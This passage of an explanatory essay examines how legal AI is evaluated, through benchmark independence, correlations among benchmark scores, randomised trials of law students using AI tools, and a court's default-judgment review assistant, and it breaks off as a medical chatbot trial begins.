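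The middle option has the most problems, as its proposers admit. Large firms would want tests of their own work, which rarely includes eviction defence. They might also insist on seeing the results first, since otherwise other firms could benefit without contributing. The first option needs a wealthy institution that can do all the work itself. Guha and colleagues suggest a large foundation devoted to law, or NIST if it regains the resources it lost in recent government cuts, although they question whether a federal body could write tests of state law.

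The third option is the easiest to defend. Tenants can't run their own trial of a product the way a big firm can. The civil legal needs test is close to what the paper recommends, and it produced information that a legal-aid office can use.

It also shows how hard independence is to achieve. NextLadder, which partnered with Vals AI on the test, invested in Vals AI in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. The venture capital firm a16z led that $40 million round, and its *Investing in Vals* described the founders' work as building "AI's independent scorekeeper". A month later, a16z took part in a round that valued Harvey at $15.5 billion, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). Sequoia, an early backer of Vals AI, also joined that round. Vals AI therefore shares two investors with Harvey, whose benchmark it ran in October.

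Nobody has shown that these ties affected any result, and low scores for every leading model would do little to help sales. But if Vals AI ranks Harvey's products against competitors' again, as it did in 2025, buyers should know about the shared investors, and a public body or a university would have good reason to repeat at least part of the test.

### How much context a test can include

These benchmarks make it harder to separate benchmarks from evaluation in context, because a test can specify who is asking, which state's law applies and on what date. It can also leave out a fact and give credit to a model that notices the omission. Tests can cover more than legal accuracy. Guha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tenants facing eviction, which evaluators should also assess for tone and clarity. Kelsall and colleagues asked for metrics designed for particular kinds of law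 and countries, and several now exist.

Cost is one limit on testing in context, because each added piece of context multiplies the number of questions. Eviction law in the United States varies by state and locality, so Guha and colleagues point out that a thorough test might have to cover every county, every year. With about 3,100 counties, 20 questions for each, and half an hour of a lawyer's time to write and check a question, testing eviction law alone would take some 31,000 hours a year, or about 17 lawyers working full time. That is within a national agency's budget but not a university department's.

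Legal benchmarks can become less reliable over time. Without web search, no model's answers on Immigration Bench reflected a March 2026 change in how the immigration authorities enforce the rules on checking employees' right to work. Lawyers will have to revise the rubrics whenever the law changes, or the benchmark will start to reward outdated advice. But each revision makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, and comparison is the main advantage of a fixed test. Contamination also builds up, and keeping half of the civil legal needs test private is a sensible precaution against it.

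Confidentiality limits legal benchmarks in a way that more money would not fix. Professional rules stop lawyers from sharing most client files, so test writers must invent files or use cleaned-up ones. Experts can make invented files realistic in the ways they think of. Real files also contain oddities that nobody would think to invent, and a model's performance on those is unknown until someone uses it on real files.

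A test without users can't measure what people do with an answer. Suppose a model gives a tenant the name and number of the right legal-aid office. The answer earns full credit under the rubric, but the tenant may not call, or may call after the deadline. The office may also be unable to take the case. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that found legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests for help because they lacked resources. If a popular chatbot started sending thousands more people to the same offices, its score would improve, but each referral would be less likely to lead to help.

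Scores are also weak evidence of how fast a profession will change. Zhang and colleagues compared demand for lawyers in different specialties with results from legal agent benchmarks, and found no systematic evidence that demand had fallen faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI performed better. In two of those specialties, patent and tax law, billable hours were already declining before generative AI was widely available. The benchmarks could still be accurate, because many clients restrict the use of AI on their work, which limits its effect on demand even if it is capable.

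People without lawyers face no such restrictions. In US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Zhang and colleagues consider the rise consistent with AI making court documents easier to draft, especially since the rise was largest in several types of case that require a lot of drafting. Researchers would have to follow these cases to find out whether the litigants did better or worse with AI.

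## Statistical studies: whether general scores predict particular work

Nobody is likely to pay for a separate test of every legal task in every county, but defenders of general scores can argue that such tests are unnecessary. If the models that do well on one test do well on nearly all of them, a general score is informative even about untested work. Researchers have tested this idea with large tables of benchmark results, and most found that scores on very different tests are positively correlated.

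### Correlation and the general factor

Suppose five models finish 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a coding test, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a tax test. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Four models move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Anyone who knew only the coding results could guess the tax results fairly well.

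The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Researchers estimate this general factor with factor analysis or principal components analysis. If every pair of k tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation in scores. That is 87% for three tests with correlations of 0.8, and 33% for three uncorrelated tests. Krakauer reports that the figure is typically 40% to 60% in tests of people.

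Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the further claim that one mental capacity causes it. A buyer who only wants a prediction can ignore the cause, but the prediction still depends on how strongly the new work correlates with the general factor. This correlation is called a loading. In the simplest case, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81. If drafting wills had a loading of 0.4, its correlation with either test would be only 0.36. Existing scores don't show the loading of untested work, so anyone defending general scores has to assume that the new work resembles the old.

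### How much one number explains

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac attributed 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The pattern also appears in Danish, where one component explained 75% of the variation across the eight tests in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024).

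*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful study for buyers because it includes tests that imitate paid work. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covering the 96 model configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks studied. One model can appear several times with different settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional work or multi-step tasks using software tools, while the others cover areas such as academic knowledge and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The work benchmarks did not form a separate group, and they correlated almost as strongly with the academic tests as with one another.

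Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the work scores slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average score would give an error of about 1. Three factors did better with the linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single index therefore seems to lose some information, but not much. But the predictors included the other work benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that academic scores alone would have been enough.

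In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed. They found that two numbers per model were enough to reconstruct most of the rest. Their program predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, or 3.93 points when it had results from five well-chosen benchmarks. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points using only data from before their release.

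That is impressive support for general scores, and it could save a developer a lot of money. It would help a law firm less in choosing between leading models, because the leading models on LegalBench differ by less than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, because it may show where a model fails.

Other figures are lower. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks it compared (its text gives their number as both 15 and 17). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind an earlier version of the index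 and reports that the first component captured only about half of the variation. The studies cover different models and tests and treat missing scores differently, so the gap between 50% and 79% has no simple interpretation.

Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% once models specialised in reasoning appeared in late 2024, but this is not yet evidence that abilities have become less correlated. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and with four models and four tests, random numbers would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer calls statistical conclusions from such small samples provisional.

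### Why scores rise together

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank these two models in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. That factor explained 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, but only about 60% once the effect of date was removed. A general score is therefore less useful to a buyer choosing among this year's models than the headline correlations suggest.

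Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for work that no developer has prepared a model for, such as applying one county's eviction rules. A higher general score would predict better advice on those rules only in the deep world.

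The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, though this component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working with software tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so the essay calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not spread to everything else. A better test would use a task that is unusual for the model, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks those are because they don't know what is in its training data.

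### Rankings that hold when scores do not

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) severely tested Hardt's claim that rankings hold up on new data. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, with 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 categories that differ from ImageNet's. A program chose the pictures from the web by their captions, without human labelling. They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent networks, from scratch on the new pictures.

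The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. If order on the two datasets were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 362,880. Accuracy was much lower on the new dataset, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with about 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The matching order is strong evidence that the designs that ranked higher on ImageNet were better designs, not just better suited to its pictures. But each of the nine had been a notable advance, so the gaps between them were wide. Salaudeen and Hardt also adjusted the training settings of each one for the new data, whereas a court or law firm usually takes a finished model as it is.

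Rankings of finished language models agree less from one benchmark to another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put about 76% of pairs in the same order. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Spearman's ρ for the same data, and Epoch AI's ρ of 0.73 would correspond to a τ of roughly 0.54.

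Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had been better prepared for certain tests. This need not involve contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had argued that practice on the same kind of task can make one family of models look better than another. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ reached 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average. The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%.

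The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so the result may not hold for the largest models or for long written work. Equal preparation also requires training data, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid that problem by giving a model one solved example, then training it on the test questions with its most frequent answer to each question as the target. In published results, versions of one mathematical model that other teams had trained further beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points. After the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, ordinary testing also greatly underestimated models that had not had such training.

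These experiments support the idea of a general factor, but they concern what a model could do after further training. They are useful to a firm that plans to train a model on its own contracts. The rankings agreed less on models' present performance, which is what a tenant using a chatbot gets, including any gaps in the model's preparation.

### Office tasks and very easy questions

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, concluded that traditional rankings poorly predict how well models do practical work as agents. The study tested 35 model configurations on searching files, processing spreadsheets and querying databases. The test fills 19 question templates with new values each time, so a model can't memorise the answers. Most configurations took the full set of 570 questions eight times. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors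 on these tasks.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company that made the benchmark, and most of the models were open ones from those two families; only one was commercial. Zhu's larger comparison suggests the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because a correlation shrinks when the models compared have similar scores. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, and the models on a buyer's shortlist have only a quarter of the full spread of scores on the first test, the correlation within the shortlist would be about 0.32. A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide for choosing among the last few candidates.

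*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies a stricter test to commonsense benchmarks by examining whether their scores help predict performance on related practical language tasks once model size and scores on other kinds of test are known. The scores were uneven predictors. A specialised benchmark may therefore add little to a general score, even for tasks it ought to predict.

Models with high scores can also be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, as missed items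 do on a long rubric.

The models also differed much more in consistency. Twelve of them scored between 98.5% and 100% on a measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. The second measure matters much more to a registry that processes filings without a person checking each one.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less worrying for work with plain text. The results are not evidence against a general factor, since the models with the best general scores may well also be the most consistent.

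### Ten models on two legal leaderboards

Vals AI publishes leaderboards for LegalBench, which tests short answers, and Immigration Bench, which tests written advice. Comparing them gives a small check within law. Ten models are both in the top 38 on the LegalBench list of 1 October 2026 and among the 25 on the Immigration Bench list of 28 October. The table ranks these ten against one another.

| Model | LegalBench score | Rank | Immigration Bench score | Rank |
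|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% | 1 | 75.44% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 2 | 68.08% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% | 3 | 63.41% | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.31% | 4 | 65.98% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21% | 5 | 68.26% | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.42% | 6 | 57.53% | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 85.26% | 7 | 66.54% | 6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% | 8 | 66.73% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% | 9 | 68.05% | 4 |
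| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84.07% | 10 | 55.66% | 10 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 88, so the correlation is 1 − 528/990, or 0.47. This is lower than the typical figures for general benchmarks, but ten models are too few to prove much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.85, which is compatible with a strong relationship or none. The result also depends heavily on the model that came first on both lists and the one that came last on both. Among the other eight, the correlation is −0.05.

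All ten models also come from the top of a list of 149, and their LegalBench scores are within 4.5 points of one another. That narrow range would lower the correlation even if the two tests agreed well across all models, so the comparison can't show that LegalBench fails to predict immigration advice. Still, a 2.6-point lead on LegalBench is not a good reason for a firm to choose Gemini 3.8 Flash over Grok 4.7 for immigration work, because Grok 4.7 was 4.6 points ahead on Immigration Bench.

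### Better, good enough, and how it fails

The evidence is strongest for using general scores to tell which of two models is better. When the scores are far apart, the higher-scoring model is very likely to do better on most other tests, including several that imitate paid work. Testing whether it would also help its users more requires experiments with people.

Whether a model is good enough depends on how well it does the work itself and how much error the work can tolerate. Its rank among other models doesn't measure either. The best design in the ImageNot study was still the best on the new pictures, but it was right about 60% of the time instead of 85%. The clear winner on Immigration Bench gave complete answers to barely a quarter of the questions.

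A general score is least helpful for predicting how a model will fail in a particular office. On immigration rules from 2025 and 2026, all 25 models combined met only about 29% of the rubric items. A firm could not have avoided that weakness by choosing a higher-ranked model, and it would have needed questions on recent rules to discover it.

*Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2024), a critique of 23 benchmarks, makes a proposal that fits these findings. It argues for moving from fixed tests to profiles of how a model behaves. Evaluators would use benchmarks as a first filter, then study the remaining models on the intended task, and repeat the checks regularly after the chosen model is in use.

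Suppose a law firm is considering 40 models, and general scores correlate at 0.73 with performance on the firm's own work. If both are normally distributed, a rough calculation shows that the best model for the firm will be among the ten with the highest general scores nearly nine times in ten, but will have the highest score only about three times in ten. Trying only those ten would spare the firm 30 trials at a modest risk of missing the best model. If the firm chose the top scorer without any trials, it would usually miss the best one.

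The risk is greater if the firm intends to train a model on its own documents. A small, inexpensive model may score low only because it had little training on the test format, as the experiments with equal preparation suggest. If the firm filtered models by published scores, it would discard this one before finding out how well it could perform after training.

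## Controlled experiments with people using AI

A benchmark tests a system alone, but in a law firm or a court the results also depend on the people who use it. They may ignore a right answer, accept a wrong one, or spend more time checking than the system saves. In 2002 Virginia began giving its judges a risk score for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep a quarter of these offenders out of prison. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) recounts Stevenson and Doleac's study of the results. The judges departed from the scores for some groups, such as young defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall, neither of which a test of the score's accuracy could have shown.

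A randomised experiment measures the person and the AI tool together. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the tool or without it (the control group), give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results. Random assignment should make skill and motivation about equal in the two groups. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in the results is probably due to the tool.

### Faster work, similar grades

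In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota completed four assignments of the kind junior lawyers receive, after about two hours of training in GPT-4 (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Half used GPT-4 to draft a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a house-painting contract. The other half used it for a page of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client about an allergen. Each half did the other two assignments without it, so each group served as the control for the other. One researcher marked all the work on a given task without knowing who had used GPT-4, and the students recorded their own time.

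| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −12% |

GPT-4 saved a statistically significant amount of time on all four tasks, but it significantly improved quality only on the contract, by about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. On the complaint and the contract, weaker students gained the most. The students did not know their grades, yet they correctly ranked the four tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped.

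The instructions may partly explain why the benefit was in speed. Choi and colleagues paid the students a flat rate and told them that the client wanted a low bill, so they should stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. A student with a better draft could finish early instead of improving it further. The trial was also too small to detect modest changes in quality. In addition, 22 people dropped out and were replaced, although the two final groups had similar grades and years of study.

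Nielsen and colleagues used an older tool and a larger sample. In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 206 students from nine American law schools read three complaints and answered questions about them. The tool, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, could write a one-sentence summary of a complaint and highlight the words that most influenced the summary. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the summary, the highlighting, both or neither.

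Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those without AI, a saving of 29.7%. Summaries alone saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those who had only the highlighting. Accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. The test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so a small loss remains possible.

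The summaries didn't help, even though they were good. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged fit to publish. But a one-sentence summary of a lawsuit is not much help to someone who has to find an address or a particular allegation in the text. A benchmark of summaries would have scored them highly and would probably have ignored the tool's highlighting, which was a by-product. Liao and Xiao imagined a similar case, in which an email program writes good summaries that don't help anyone reply.

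Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, but a contract guaranteed their academic freedom, and ETH Zurich paid the costs. A bigger concern is that the team had not preregistered a hypothesis about which form of help would work, and chose the time comparisons after collecting the data.

### Better work with newer tools

By the autumn of 2024, some models worked through a problem in steps before answering, and some products searched a legal database first. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested one of each in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: OpenAI's o1-preview, and Vincent AI from the legal research company vLex. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, they recruited 127 participants from more than 250 students and ran the experiment throughout October. The students, from Minnesota and Michigan, completed six assignments, some with one of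 the tools and some without AI.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reported the first results in detail. On four of the six assignments, quality rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. On five of the six, students finished 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only task that involved a business deal.

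Much of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professional tone. Students with o1-preview also wrote deeper analysis on three assignments, but there was little evidence that either tool made the work more accurate. Polished writing can mislead the people who mark it, as it did at first in the Polish exam. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, and work done with Vincent AI contained 3. An early version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the Vincent AI figure as roughly the same as that for students without AI.

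That version also reports "productivity" gains of up to 140% for o1-preview, while the published article gives a range of 50% to 130% for the two tools. Even the lower figures should not replace the separate results for quality and time. If the largest gain in quality (28%) and the largest saving in time (28%) had occurred on the same task, average quality divided by average time would have risen by 1.28/0.72 − 1, or about 78%. The 140% must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps one that averages the students' individual ratios and so gives great weight to a few who worked very fast.

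Schwarcz and colleagues received money from two law firms and the two law schools. OpenAI and vLex gave the participants free access but provided no funding. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of economic research on AI, includes the experiment among four trials of complex work. Speed increased in all four, and quality generally improved.

### What students retain without the AI

An assistant might improve today's memo while leaving its user less able to answer a judge's question tomorrow. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. They predicted that students who had used AI to understand the law would do worse once they lost it. In the autumn of 2025 the students worked through four linked tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI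 Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes:

1. They had up to 75 minutes to write a memo summarising an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI, the sources or their memo.
3. They had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem. They could consult their own first memo but not AI.
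4. They all had 20 minutes to revise this second memo with Gemini.

The prediction was wrong. Students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and later, working without AI, they also applied the rule better. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the later advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

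There may be a simpler explanation, which is that the students who had used AI reasoned no better but worked from better notes, since students had their first memo in front of them during the application task. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more directly because students answered them from memory. On those questions, the researchers report only that AI had done no harm. That still counts against the prediction, but it is weaker than Minnesota Law's claim that AI appeared to strengthen independent reasoning.

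A reader of the Leiter Reports post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the packet had fewer than 5,000 words, that they had tested the time limit in advance, and that the control group used 69.46 minutes on average. That average supports the objection as much as the reply, because nobody could exceed 75 minutes, and an average so close to the limit suggests that many students used nearly all their time. The advantage of AI might shrink if people had an afternoon, but lawyers often have less time than that.

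At the revision stage, weak memos tended to improve and some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that made their wording less precise. Some of this pattern would appear even if the revisions had no effect. Marking is inexact, so some of the top memos got there by luck, and these will tend to score lower on a second marking. A control group revising without AI would have shown how much of the decline was due to luck, but everyone used AI at this stage. Choi and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing how well grades on one task predicted grades on another, with and without GPT-4.

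### A court helps to design the test

The trials described so far used assignments that professors wrote or adapted. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) instead began with a problem at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued because the other side never responded. Only 6% of people sued over debts in this court respond. When they don't, the court has to find any mistakes in the claim, because nobody else is likely to point them out.

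The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. A case file averages about 55 pages, and a court attorney has about four minutes to check it against more than a dozen legal requirements. Many claimants are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from the original lender. If the court grants a faulty request, the debtor may lose part of their wages over a debt that is too old to enforce or that the company cannot show it owns.

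Stanford's legal researchers and computer scientists worked with the court's judges and attorneys over several rounds to turn the review into seven requirements with written instructions. Trained law students applied the instructions to 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students checked each case independently, taking an average of 14.1 minutes each, and the majority view on each requirement became the ground truth. The students agreed on at least 88% of cases for every requirement, though Cohen's kappa was only moderate for two of the requirements.

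The audit found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit or missing proof that the company owned the debt. It also found that 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. Unlike the F1 score in the registry example, these categories separate minor errors from serious ones.

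With 188 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 4% is roughly 2% to 8%. If the sample is typical and the court handles 30,000 requests a year, it may therefore grant about 600 to 2,400 judgments a year that it should refuse. Instead of using software, the court could give every case the 14 minutes that the students took. This would require about 5,000 more hours a year, the work of roughly three full-time attorneys. Worledge and colleagues accept that more reviewers would help, but point out that the number of cases is rising. They did not compare adding reviewers with using the assistant.

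### The assistant and the trial

The team's Default Assistant converts the scanned papers into text and searches for pages that relate to a requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out relevant quotations and tables, and a program checks that each one appears in the file. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that links to the evidence. The reviewer makes the decision. The team used 20 cases to develop the assistant and kept 168 for testing.

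The 66 participants in the trial were law students who were new to this work. After 80 minutes of training that a court attorney had helped design, students with and without the assistant worked in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases using the same checklist, with a limit of ten minutes per case. This would produce 792 reviews, but the published analysis uses 408, 204 from each group, without explaining the difference.

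Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, so errors fell by nearly half. The table gives the results for each requirement and the accuracy of the assistant alone.

| Requirement | Reviews with a real defect (of 204) | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
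|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Every owner of the debt since then | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn statement supporting the claim | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% |
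| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the payment date, the balance and the address, which reviewers have to find by searching through many pages. A reviewer can check a quoted date much faster than they can find it. The assistant barely affected accuracy on the last requirement, where the two sums are in known places.

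Accuracy has the same weakness here as in the registry example, because most requirements are satisfied in most cases. A reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would be right 93.8% of the time, as often as the students with the assistant and more often than the students without it. The court had done nearly that, granting judgment in all these cases, so on accuracy alone the assistant would seem to offer it no benefit.

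The published precision and recall figures are more informative. They imply that students without the assistant caught about 67 of the 89 defects and raised about 144 false alarms, while students with it caught about 75 and raised about 76 false alarms. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from rejecting fewer sound claims. The court has the opposite problem, because it rejects hardly anything. In a random sample of requests, it had refused none on these grounds, although the audit found major defects in six.

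Students with the assistant caught 9 of the 11 defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and students without it caught 8. One extra case is far too little to show an improvement. The evidence is better for requests that exceeded the original claim, which students caught in 17 of 18 reviews with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. When these requests are caught, the court reduces what the debtor owes.

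### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it. Researchers also call the general tendency automation bias. Over-reliance is easy to miss in an average. In an invented example, an assistant is right in 180 of 200 reviews and wrong in 20. Without its advice, people decide correctly in 155 of the reviews where it is right and 15 of those where it is wrong. With its advice, those numbers change to 172 and 12. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 92%, but in three reviews the assistant has led people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

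For each requirement, Worledge and colleagues took the cases in which the assistant was wrong and compared how often students with and without it reached the right answer. Students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they did somewhat worse on these cases than students without it. The loss was small for any one requirement but occurred across most of them, and the gains from good advice were larger.

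The assistant quotes the file to limit this problem. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a fluent explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. But the trial had no group that received recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations helped.

Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is some evidence that the students were checking the advice. They were slightly worse than the assistant at comparing the sum requested with the original claim. On debtors' addresses, they also caught one defect fewer than students working without the assistant, even though their overall accuracy was higher. A court that adopted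 the assistant would want to track such cases separately, because bad advice harms different people from those who benefit from good advice.

### The fairness test and the real court

To test for bias, the team replaced each defendant's name throughout the file with names that Americans tend to associate with a particular race and gender. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, using Asian, Black, Hispanic and white names for women and men. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups compared, and the team could statistically rule out a difference larger than two points.

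This is reassuring about names, but Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that addresses and spending patterns might also reveal a person's race, and they did not vary those. They tested the assistant alone, so the result doesn't show whether a human reviewer using it treats people equally. The assistant could also be equally accurate for two groups and still harm one more. If it missed more defects in one group's cases and raised more false alarms in the other's, the first group would face more unjust judgments.

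The trial was also easier than the court's real work in some respects. Students had a checklist, which court staff did not use in the same form, and up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might catch more additional defects under the court's usual pressure, because hurried staff would miss more without it. They also warn that it might save less time, and their figures support this. Students with the assistant spent a little over four minutes on the seven requirements, while court attorneys already average about four minutes on more than a dozen. The assistant might therefore improve the court's decisions without saving time.

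Staff who use the assistant every day might come to trust it too much, or start ignoring its advice. It could also make the law harder to change, since someone has to rewrite and retest part of the software whenever judges read a requirement differently. Some judges in Los Angeles are already considering a stricter view of hearsay evidence. The team is planning a year-long study in the court, which should provide better evidence on both points than a four-hour session can.

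### Patients and programmers

Experiments in two other fields show how much a system's test results can differ from its results with users. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes a trial with 1,298 British adults, led by Andrew Bean of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

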